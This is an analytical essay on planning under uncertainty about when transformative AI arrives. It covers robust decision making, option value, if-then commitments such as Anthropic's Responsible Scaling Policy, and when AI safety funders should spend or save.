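The example funder can do a small version of this analysis by hand. It counts a plan as acceptable if the plan achieves at least 60% of what the best plan would have achieved in the same future, then varies AI's arrival date and the exponent that measures how slowly returns diminish. The 31–69 split fails if AI arrives in three years and the exponent is above about 0.44. The even split fails if the exponent is above about 0.74, whatever the date.

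The exponent for AI safety work is plausibly between 0.3 and 0.5, so the board has reason to worry about the first of these failures but not much about the second. It reached this conclusion without anyone giving a probability for either date. However, it did have to choose the 60% standard, and a stricter one would rule out both plans more often.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on sustainable development over the 21st century. No fixed strategy performed well across the futures they simulated. The most promising one set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy each year to meet them, within a limit on costs. They then asked a group of RAND experts, standing in for the interested parties, to imagine surprises that would break with current trends. They tested the strategy against those surprises too. They didn't offer the result as policy advice, since the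 model was simple and the real interested parties hadn't taken part.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in seven American states, as well as to farms and cities in Mexico. In 2010, the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation began studying whether it could keep doing so for the next fifty years. They used robust decision making because past flows were no longer a reliable guide to future ones, and the projections disagreed.

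The analysts combined different river flows, levels of demand and operating rules into 23,508 futures. Under existing management, the system failed to deliver enough water in many of them. The lower states were at risk when the long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Officials could watch for those conditions without agreeing on how likely they were.

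The study then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, water recycling and desalination. The simulated managers adopted measures one at a time, when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set thresholds. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead, the main reservoir for the lower states, cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost $4.75–5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The method couldn't be used to determine which was better, because that depends on how much people will pay for reliability.

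In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom compared these adaptive plans with two fixed ones. Leaving management unchanged led to large regrets in dry futures, and adopting every measure at once led to large regrets in wet ones. The adaptive plans were more balanced, though they still invested too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. In many plausible futures, no package of measures was enough. Bloom used probabilities only at the end, for the one question that depended on them, which was whether the region needed more drastic changes, such as new pricing and water markets. Bloom estimated that it probably would if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%.

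The states then developed the measures with the least regret. It's hard to know how much the method helped, since nobody can observe what the states would have done without it. Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, cite the unexpected length and severity of the drought as a sign that the river's future is still deeply uncertain, and discuss similar methods for its future operating rules.

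### What people have done for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full study of this kind for AI strategy, so there are no results to compare with those for the Colorado. One proposal is to simulate AI companies, governments and the public as separate agents, each with its own goals. Analysts would vary the speed of capability gains, the number of secret projects and the public's willingness to resist, then test policies such as chip monitoring, audits and licences. This approach, called *exploratory modelling*, involves running a model many times under different assumptions to explore possible outcomes rather than predict one. Cook and Corlouer's model of AI safety spending is also quantitative, but they used it to find the best schedule for a given set of inputs.

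Most work on AI uses a handful of scenarios and expert judgement. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, which describes the research group Convergence Analysis's approach, recommends judging strategies across several plausible futures because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than picking a date and optimising for it. They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, because an official who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

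The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has come closer to a systematic test. In CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators considered more than forty policies for Europe against five futures:

- AI progress slows to a plateau.
- A few companies dominate.
- The United States and China race each other.
- Countries cooperate after an accident or a clear warning.
- AI automates its own development.

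CFG kept twenty policies that the evaluators thought would do well in all five, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These are informed opinions, and many futures besides these five are possible. CFG also warns governments against adopting only some of the listed policies, because some depend on others. For example, a joint European AI laboratory would need the computing power that a separate policy is meant to provide. A policy is less robust than its score implies if it works in every future only when governments also adopt several others.

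### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project tests policies by writing out one future in great detail. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a policy proposal to describe a plausible course of events in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether any government or company could gain by acting differently.

The project changed its plans as a result. It was writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. The writers realised that a solid agreement would need ways for each country to check on the other, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop the technology, and moved it up their list of real-world priorities.

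The AI Futures Project also uses the method to criticise making AI companies liable for harm. In its example, an American company is using an unreleased model to speed up its research fiftyfold, isn't sure the model is safe, and has a Chinese rival two months behind. A liability law would have little effect on whether the company continues. The AI Futures Project accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different scenario, in which liability might work well. The two sides can at least see from the exercise that they disagree about what is likely to happen.

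The project notes that a proposal that passes this test may still be bad. It also warns that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they have described in detail, and recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended future, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader objected that the story assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028, and leaves out the possibility that the government might take over the AI companies. A simulation with thousands of futures could leave out the same possibility if nobody thought to include it. But once somebody raised it, the modellers could add it and rerun the simulation, whereas adding it to a long story would mean rewriting much of the text.

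### Can anyone simulate AI well enough?

The Colorado analysts had a detailed model of the river and its reservoirs, and long records of its flow. Sarma and colleagues report that no model with validated parameters links AI capabilities to changes in society. They think it is difficult to estimate even how an AI system's coding ability affects a programmer's productivity.

That objection would rule out using a simulation to predict a date, but it is weaker against robust decision making, which needs only a range of futures wide enough to include something close to what happens. Analysts could test every policy under both Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views of the software-only singularity, without deciding who is right, and see which policies' results depend on the answer.

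Climate policy, where the pace of technology is also in dispute, offers a precedent. In 2016, Molina-Perez tested seven policies for spreading clean energy, using 12 climate scenarios and 300 combinations of assumptions about technology. No policy was robust in all of them. In most futures where clean technology was hard to transfer to developing countries, no policy met both the cost and the climate targets. Governments can therefore work on that specific obstacle, even though the model can't estimate how likely it is.

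A harder problem is that analysts can reintroduce probabilities without noticing. Suppose a policy works whenever AI arrives late and fails whenever it arrives early. The policy succeeds in 80% of 5,000 simulated futures if 1,000 of them have an early arrival, but in only 20% if 4,000 do. The modellers chose those proportions, so neither percentage is evidence of the policy's real chance of success. Analysts can avoid this by reporting the conditions under which a policy fails instead of the share of futures in which it fails.

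AI could make such models cheaper to build but may not make them more trustworthy. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) warned organisations against relying on language models for strategy, partly because there was little evidence that they reasoned well about uncertain futures. That assessment is out of date now that the best AI forecasting programs nearly match professional human forecasters. But Pilditch also argued that some uncertainties cannot be resolved with the available information, however capable the reasoner, and this still applies.

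For now, small models of narrow questions seem more promising than a simulation of the whole world. For instance, a government could vary the arrival date, the training time for evaluators and the speed at which companies release AI models to see under what conditions a new testing laboratory would open too late. It could check most of those inputs against experience.

### Is an acceptable plan good enough for the worst case?

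A plan that does fairly well everywhere may still fail in the future that matters most. The example funder's even split achieves 71% of the best possible result on either date. But if preventing a catastrophe in the three-year future takes 8 units of preparation, and anything less is wasted, the even split fails because it produces only 7.1 units there.

Reaching 8 units costs $64 million. The remaining $36 million would achieve 6 units in the fifteen-year future, which just meets the 60% standard. So a suitable plan exists, but the funder will find it only if the funder's measure of success includes the 8-unit threshold. The funder also has to know roughly where the threshold is, and nobody knows that for AI.

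CFG's proposal to unify Europe's capital markets has a similar weakness. The reform is partly meant to let governments and companies raise money quickly if AI began to automate its own development. It would require harmonising insolvency and financial rules across 27 countries, which CFG rates as very difficult and politically unlikely. CFG also says that the capacity to act would already have to be in place when such automation began. If it begins in 2027 or 2028, the reform will almost certainly come too late to help.

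Lempert and colleagues end their analysis by describing the few futures in which the chosen robust strategy fails, so that decision-makers can see what they are betting against and decide whether to pay for a separate hedge. For a government following CFG's list, one of those futures is an arrival before 2029, and the hedge would have to be something the government could finish within a year or two, such as an emergency plan.

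## When is it worth paying now to be able to act later?

Paying now is worthwhile if the preparation would take longer than the warning allows, and if being ready would do enough good to justify the money wasted in futures where nobody needs the preparation. Someone who expects enough warning to prepare can usually wait.

*Option value* is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A government that trains AI evaluators today, before deciding what to regulate, is buying such an option.

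### Clearing a forest

The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed it for decisions that can't be undone, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. For example, a landowner can clear a forest for farming now or leave it standing for a while. The value of the farm is certain, but nobody has checked whether the forest contains plants with valuable genes. A simple cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it for good, and leaves out the option of waiting to find out what it contains before deciding.

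The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a numerical example of such a case. If the forest turns out to be valuable, an owner who waited keeps it and gets 320. If not, the owner clears it late and gets 140. An owner who had committed to preserving it forever would get 320 in the first case and 60 in the second. If the two outcomes are equally likely, being free to decide later is worth 40 more than that commitment.

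Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, where θ is the unknown fact and E means expected value:

option value = E[max(keep(θ), clear(θ))] − max(E[keep(θ)], E[clear(θ)])

The first term is what the owner expects from learning θ and then choosing the better use of the land. The second is what the owner expects from choosing now. The first is never smaller, because an owner who learns θ can always ignore it. But if the owner learns nothing by waiting, the two are equal and there is no reason to postpone.

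In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whatever the owner does. That is roughly true of information about AI timelines, since a foundation will see next year's models whether or not it builds anything. It is less true of how to test those models, which people learn mostly by testing them.

Option value favours whichever step is easier to undo. Both sides of the argument over AI regulation can appeal to it because people disagree about which step that is. The CGO's *Regulatory real options* observes that governments rarely repeal regulations, which is a reason to wait before passing any. But a government can't recall a dangerous model once thieves have copied it. The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where the money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and the damage from warming can't be undone.

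In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose capping how fast a technology can grow and adjusting the cap as people learn about it. People learn by using the technology more, which may permanently spread something dangerous, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. In their model, this policy gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee.

### Warning time and building time

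Suppose the example funder could build a testing institute for $10 million over two years. The funder thinks there is a 40% chance that AI arrives early, in which case the institute does $60 million worth of good if it is ready. If AI arrives late, the funder will need a new institute designed for later models, and will have time to build it then. That later institute adds the same value to every plan, so we can leave it out.

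Building the institute now is worth 0.4 × 60 − 10 = $14 million. The value of waiting depends on how early the warning comes. With one year's warning, the funder can't finish in time, so waiting is worth nothing. With three years' warning, the funder can build the institute only if it's needed, so waiting is worth 0.4 × (60 − 10) = $20 million. That is $6 million more than building now, because there is a 60% chance of not having to spend the $10 million.

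So the funder should compare the warning time with the building time. Its early date is three years away, which means a three-year warning would have to arrive today. The funder can wait a year at most.

A funder unsure how much warning it will get can calculate how likely a timely warning must be for waiting to be the better choice.

| Credence in early arrival | Value of building now | Value of waiting, if the warning is timely | Chance of timely warning needed to justify waiting |
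|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
| 40% | $14 million | $20 million | 70% |
| 60% | $26 million | $30 million | 87% |
| 80% | $38 million | $40 million | 95% |

Recent experience suggests warnings can come late. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 came only three months after an update that changed little. If the forecast is right, a funder that treated it as the warning had about two to fourteen months before such a system arrived. An institute that takes two years to set up, if started then, would open in late 2028.

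False alarms matter less in this example. If the alarm also went off in half of the late futures, waiting for a three-year warning would still be worth $17 million. If it always went off, waiting would be worth $14 million, the same as building now. The funder also gains little by waiting if the institute would still be useful in the late future, because the funder would then have to pay the $10 million sooner or later.

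Research on factories supports the idea that building time matters. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty discourages firms from investing when construction is quick. When construction is slow enough, some uncertainty encourages them to invest, though a lot still discourages them. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* reports that firms facing long delays may build slightly earlier but on a smaller scale.

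Waiting for better information can also mean acting too late to be effective. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. They argue that the case for strong intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence improves.

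### Paying to shorten the building time

The funder could start with a limited pilot instead of building the whole institute or doing nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) includes this option in its model of how companies adopt AI. The pilot is worth paying for only if it improves what the company can do later.

Suppose the funder can spend $2 million now on a small team, a site and agreements with AI companies. This cuts the remaining building time to one year, but finishing the institute still costs $10 million. The plan is worth 0.4 × 50 − 2 = $18 million whether the warning comes one year ahead or three. That beats building now and is only slightly worse than waiting for a three-year warning. If no warning comes, the $2 million is wasted, so this plan is better than building now only if the funder expects at least a year's warning in more than 80% of early futures.

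Preparation creates a real option only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites three from earlier research: a credible right to act later, a limit on losses, and a genuine decision to make when the time comes. The funder's team would fail the first condition if AI companies could refuse to let it test their models. So would a government agency that had plenty of experts but no legal power to act on what they found.

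### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply this reasoning to governments. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while building the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They make four assumptions:

- Transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
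- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The last assumption applies the testing-institute argument on a larger scale. Winter and Bullock expect recruitment, secure testing and well-designed legal powers to take so long that a government that waits until the risks are obvious will probably start too late.

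Many of their proposals would give governments better information. They want AI companies to disclose information publicly and also send confidential reports to a federal agency. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want outside audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, since California's SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves catastrophic risks.

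One proposal is to let regulators update legal definitions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law, which would have taken much longer than a change by an agency.

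To support testing, Winter and Bullock would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis, a wider mandate and more money, since its British counterpart gets about ten times as much funding. They would also have governments hire more experts than current rules require, and they suggest a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies.

The value of being able to act later is also a reason not to close off options too early. In 2025, Congress considered banning most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Had the ban passed, Congress would probably have struggled to repeal it or to replace the state laws with a federal one, since it passed only 27 bills into law in 2023.

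### Is almost any cost justified?

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would set almost no limit on the money, staff time and political capital that governments put into these measures. They argue that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure a thousand times over, even if it has a 95% chance of being wasted.

A 5% chance isn't enough to justify the testing institute. Its expected benefit would be 0.05 × $60 million = $3 million, which is less than its $10 million cost. In general, if a measure has a 5% chance of working, its benefit if it works has to be more than 20 times its cost.

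Winter and Bullock would reply that much more is at stake for governments. Suppose a good transition to advanced AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, an invented figure, and a measure costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working. The measure breaks even if success raises the chance of a good transition by 0.02 percentage points, which is plausible for many measures. But to be worth a thousand times its cost, it would have to raise that chance by 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a reporting rule or a hiring reform.

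The argument also leaves out the government's other options. If two measures each cost $1 billion and need the same hundred experts, a government should choose the one with a 50% chance of working over the one with a 5% chance, even if both would pay for themselves. More money can't quickly produce more experts, and a party that uses up its political support on a large agency may not have enough votes left to pass an audit law.

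Large stakes also magnify small harms. Winter and Bullock count lost innovation as the only cost that matters, and expect their measures to cause very little. But a measure that reduced AI's benefits by 0.1% of $100 trillion would cost society $100 billion, a hundred times its budget. They limit their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but then most cases depend on that judgement, and the 5% argument adds little.

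The essay makes a good case that governments should spend much more than they do now, but it doesn't show that they can stop comparing costs and benefits.

### What could go wrong with the new capacity

Some critics fear that regulators with more power will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk but think elected politicians can control it through oversight. They add that most of their measures provide information and staff, not powers that are easy to abuse. Bullock (2026) argues that companies may benefit too, because a competent regulator can target regulation better if the public suddenly demands it.

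Flexible rules can also let government bypass the public, for instance when an agency skips consultation to act faster. Winter and Bullock think flexibility and public input can be balanced, and that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something undemocratic, such as a rushed, secret state project to build advanced AI.

They leave out one obvious measure, expanding emergency powers, because they take the danger of government abuse seriously. They say the American government appears to have misused such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They would instead require officials to use AI systems that refuse illegal orders. The Anthropic example also weakens their answer about oversight, because they rely partly on the White House to provide it in the United States.

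They argue that private regulators would not be enough, because the leading proposals still need a competent government office to license the regulators. An industry group also can't force a company to follow its rules.

Capacity can also disappear before anyone needs it. One reader of Bullock's article argued that a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, which lets the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, makes it hard to build an expert staff. Another reader said the harder problem is deciding when to use the option.

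### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is meant to settle that problem in advance. The parties agree now on a measure that takes effect if AI reaches a stated capability. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules to keep regulation flexible.

People who disagree about dates can still agree on a rule for when to act, because each expects to pay only if the action is needed. Forecasters A and B from the earlier examples give early arrival 70% and 10%. Building the testing institute now is worth $32 million to A but −$4 million to B, so B votes against it. If they instead agree to build it only when AI passes a test that reliably gives three years' warning, the rule is worth $35 million to A and $5 million to B, so both can support it. But A would rather build now if the test has less than about a 91% chance of giving enough warning.

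Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best-known example. If a model passed certain thresholds, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't introduce them in time, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

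In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its assessment of the policy alongside version 3.0. The commitments had pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and it had activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025. But the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

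Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but that mostly didn't happen. It concluded that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, so the new policy separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its future plans are now public goals instead of firm commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he appreciated its honesty. Anthropic's version list shows three more revisions by the end of May.

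Forecaster A therefore has to worry about the rule changing as well as the test failing. A law would be harder to change than a company policy, but a badly chosen threshold written into law would also be harder to correct.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating capabilities as "trip wires" that will set off a response. AI has passed professional exams, outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years and gained users very quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Their reasons are that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people dispute their significance when they are crossed, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

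This is strong evidence that governments won't react to a milestone on their own, but weaker evidence against if-then rules, because no government had agreed to do anything when AI passed a bar exam. Anthropic had attached a measure to its threshold, and it carried out the part it could do alone, but the part that depended on persuading others failed.

A rule might therefore work better if it specifies who must act and what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic activated its safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. A law could similarly apply the measure unless a developer shows that its model is below the threshold. This would cause more false alarms, so it suits measures that impose little burden or are easy to reverse.

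Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that make officials reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. People could still disagree about whether these triggers have been met. For example, METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's speed-up doesn't mean that AI did more than half of the research.

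The trigger also has to come early enough. If a testing institute takes two years to build and work starts only when the dangerous capability appears, it will open two years late. For security, Sarma and colleagues want governments to respond to a model's capabilities before its release, which requires access to the model and people who can test it. Measurable job losses are an early enough trigger for supporting workers if the benefit system already exists.

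### Can long-timeline work wait?

Some people make an option-value argument for doing short-timeline work first. If AI arrives early, funders won't get a second chance to do that work, and if it arrives late, they will still have plenty of time for long-timeline work.

The argument depends on the funder having money later. Suppose the example funder expects another $100 million in three years, too late for short-timeline work. If delaying long-timeline work loses nothing, the funder should put about $62 million of today's money into short-timeline work, instead of $31 million. Putting all $100 million into short-timeline work would lose only about 2% of the expected good.

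But some work has to be done in stages over years, and extra money later can't make up for a late start. A student needs about five years for a doctorate and perhaps ten more to become senior enough to advise a government. Movements grow from their existing members, so at the 10–25% annual growth that Forethought estimates for effective altruism, one that starts three years late will be 25–49% smaller at any later date. If a dollar spent on long-timeline work three years from now achieves only as much as fifty cents spent today, the best amount to spend on short-timeline work falls from $62 million to $46 million.

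Funders can judge urgency better by comparing how long each project takes with how long remains until it's needed. An emergency plan that takes one year to write and is needed in three can be started up to two years from now, and a plan written later would fit newer models. It shouldn't wait the full two years, though, because AI could arrive sooner than forecast. A student who will take fifteen years to become useful, and will be needed in fifteen, has to start now.

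A funder can also end up postponing long-timeline work indefinitely. If in three years it still thinks early arrival is quite likely, it will have the same reason to wait again, and after a decade it may have trained nobody. It can avoid this by sorting its long-timeline projects by how long they take. Conferences and policy studies can wait for next year's budget, but the doctorates should start now.

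## Should a funder spend now or hold money back?

A funder should hold money back only if it expects each dollar to do more good later, after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first and the money stops mattering. That depends on investment returns, how likely transformative AI is to arrive in the meantime, whether good opportunities are appearing or vanishing, and how much the funder will learn by waiting.

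### What a year's wait costs

Let *r* be the yearly return on investments after inflation, *h* the chance that transformative AI arrives during the year, and *g* the change over the year in how much good a dollar can do. Then:

good done by waiting a year ÷ good done by spending now = (1 + r) × (1 − h) × (1 + g)

The funder should wait if the result is above 1. Learning which projects work raises *g*, and other donors taking the best opportunities lowers it. The chance of arrival acts as a discount rate, because money held for *t* years has only a (1 − h)ᵗ chance of being useful.

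If the early forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival within three years, with the same risk each year, *h* is 20.6%. If *g* is zero, the funder then needs a return of 26% a year to justify waiting. If the late forecast gives a 50% chance within fifteen years, *h* is 4.5% and the required return falls to 4.7%. At an ordinary return of about 5%, waiting is a clear mistake under the early forecast and makes almost no difference under the late one.

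The example funder, with 40% credence in the early forecast, faces an 11% chance that transformative AI arrives in the first year, so it needs a 12% return that year to justify holding money back. If three years pass without transformative AI, the funder's credence in the early forecast falls to 28% and the yearly chance of arrival falls to 9%, so waiting becomes somewhat more attractive.

Other donors' spending can affect this decision more than AI's arrival date does. Funders expect to give AI safety around $1.85 billion this year. If the total reached $10 billion a year by 2029, an extra dollar then would do about 43% as much good as one today, assuming the good done grows with the square root of total spending. That makes *g* about −25% a year and raises the return needed to justify waiting to 39% under the late forecast and 67% under the early one.

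*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) made this argument last December. A prediction market then forecast that Anthropic would list its shares around June 2027, and press reports suggested a valuation of $300 billion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company listed in November 2026 and was soon worth over $1.3 trillion. Anyone who gave early to act before this money arrived had less time than they expected.

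When AGI arrives also matters to donors who don't fund AI work. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* argues that if the chance of AGI next year rises, donors should move money from slow projects to fast ones, provided the slow ones would achieve nothing after AGI arrives.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell makes the best-known case for waiting. In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) interviewed him about donors who invest their money for later generations to spend. The money grows, and later donors know more about how to use it. Trammell accepts that investments can fail and that society's values can change, but thinks the benefits of waiting outweigh those risks.

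At 5% a year, a dollar grows to about $11.50 in fifty years. Under the late forecast, the money has a 10% chance of still being useful then, so its expected value is about $1.14. Under the early forecast, the chance is about one in 100,000. Waiting that long therefore makes sense only if transformative AI is far away or money will still do good after it arrives.

In the model of funders who differ in patience, Trammell also finds that the less patient funders have a first-mover advantage, because they can spend early and leave the more patient ones to fund the later years.

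Spending fairly slowly also worked best in an early model of AI safety funding, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* The best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. The post acknowledges that the model isn't correct.

### Cook and Corlouer's case for spending faster

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that AI safety funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

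Their model has a single funder that controls all the money for AI safety. Each year it divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. With their main inputs, money and research change as follows:

change in money = return on investments − research spending − influence spending

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

The 3% accounts for research becoming outdated. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, much faster than research, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. By 2022, a dollar bought 60% as much influence as in 2015. Research and influence together determine how likely AGI is to go well if it arrives in a given year. The model weights each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives that year, applies a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes, and searches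 for the spending schedule with the highest total.

Cook and Corlouer assumed that the funder's money would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% over a decade. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year until 2030 under this assumption.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
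| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Spending falls most sharply in the bottom row. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, early money achieves little by itself, so the funder saves until it can afford enough preparation to make a difference. It doesn't have time to do this if AGI is close.

Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raised the model's measure of success by 39% in the medium-difficulty case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. These gains are uncertain even within the model, since Cook and Corlouer report both 14.9% and around 30% for medium difficulty and a 2040 median.

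They also tested a "fire alarm", a clear warning shortly before AGI. A year's warning, with a fifth of the money available to spend in response, raised the measure of success by 56%. To their surprise, it also raised the recommended spending rate before the warning. A funder can therefore keep an emergency reserve and still spend faster.

Two months later, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimated what a funder gains by correcting its timeline. A funder that was nearly certain of medium timelines gained 40% by becoming convinced of short ones and changing its spending. The opposite correction gained 20%, so on these figures a funder loses more by expecting AI too late than by expecting it too early.

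Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest omission was research funded by others, which matters most if AGI comes late. The model also assumes that funders can't delay AGI and that returns diminish at the same rate throughout. Its exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because its shortest timeline had a median of 2030, several years later than the AI Futures Project now expects automated researchers, and because AI safety spending has since risen several times over. The direction of the result has held up better, since shorter timelines strengthen it.

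### Spreading gifts across uncertain dates

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) offers a much simpler rule for a donor with a fixed pot of money. Early gifts can have compounding effects and later ones benefit from better information, so a donor who can't tell which matters more should give equal amounts each year until AI makes money irrelevant. If AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, the donor spreads half the money over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the pot a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a more realistic spread of dates and a median of seven years, the donor in Dickens's model should give about 20% in the first year and less in later years.

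For the example funder, Dickens's rule gives $17.3 million a year for three years, then $4 million a year for twelve. We can check this by treating all the funder's work as one programme, in which each year's results grow with the square root of that year's spending and unspent money earns nothing. The best schedule is then $13.7 million a year for three years and $4.9 million a year afterwards. Following the rule would achieve more than 99% as much. Spending the whole $100 million in the first three years would achieve about 36% less, because returns diminish as annual spending rises.

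The rule leaves out investment returns. One reader thought this was a serious gap because some AI-focused funds might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens, who usually assumes 5%, replied that a few excellent years don't show that an investment will keep beating the market. Anyone who could reliably double their money every year should wait even under the early forecast, unless opportunities were disappearing very quickly.

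### Saving money to buy AI labour

The main new argument for waiting is that a funder could spend far more without hiring anyone if AI systems could do the work people do now. Most AI safety money pays people, and capable people are scarce.

In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 Forethought podcast episode on early-stage research, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should probably spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion rather than before it. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect investments to grow 10- to 100-fold. They also reject the assumption that money stops helping when AGI arrives, which means *h* overstates how much a donor loses by waiting.

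MacAskill and Davidson discuss the risk that new donors will crowd out old ones and the risk that a donor's values will drift during a long wait. The donor could guard against drift by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with fixed aims. MacAskill also worries that philanthropy may need real-world experience that no amount of AI thinking can speed up. Forethought thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

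Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, described a similar plan to 80,000 Hours in October 2025. Open Philanthropy might keep billions of dollars ready for "crunch time", when AI begins to automate AI research, and then spend it very quickly on AI labour. When Cotra described the plan, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries. She suggested it start preparing by repeatedly testing which of its grantees' tasks AI could do, and by tracking how much of its budget went on AI.

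Cotra thought the world might, by default, have about twelve months between automated AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence. Funders could easily waste much of that time. At Open Philanthropy, a grant could pass through as many as four layers of staff, and Cotra agreed that leaders might hesitate for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision, according to *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post urging donors to give sooner. That delay would use up a quarter to a half of the twelve months.

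AI companies might also keep their best systems to themselves, or charge too much because they want the computing power for their own research. Cotra guessed that the leading companies would still be competing closely when crunch time began, so they would keep selling. To guard against high prices, a funder could own computer chips and rent them out until it needed them, or buy shares in a chipmaker such as Nvidia. But owning chips wouldn't give the funder the right to run the latest models on them.

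Suppose the example funder expects AI labour to make a dollar five times as useful at crunch time. Ignoring investment returns, it should save its next dollar only if it sees more than a 20% chance of buying and using that labour in time. That may justify a reserve, but whether it does depends on the funder having people who can decide quickly and projects ready to use the labour.

### Why others want to spend now

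In August 2026, Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* objected to a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30–50% would be better.

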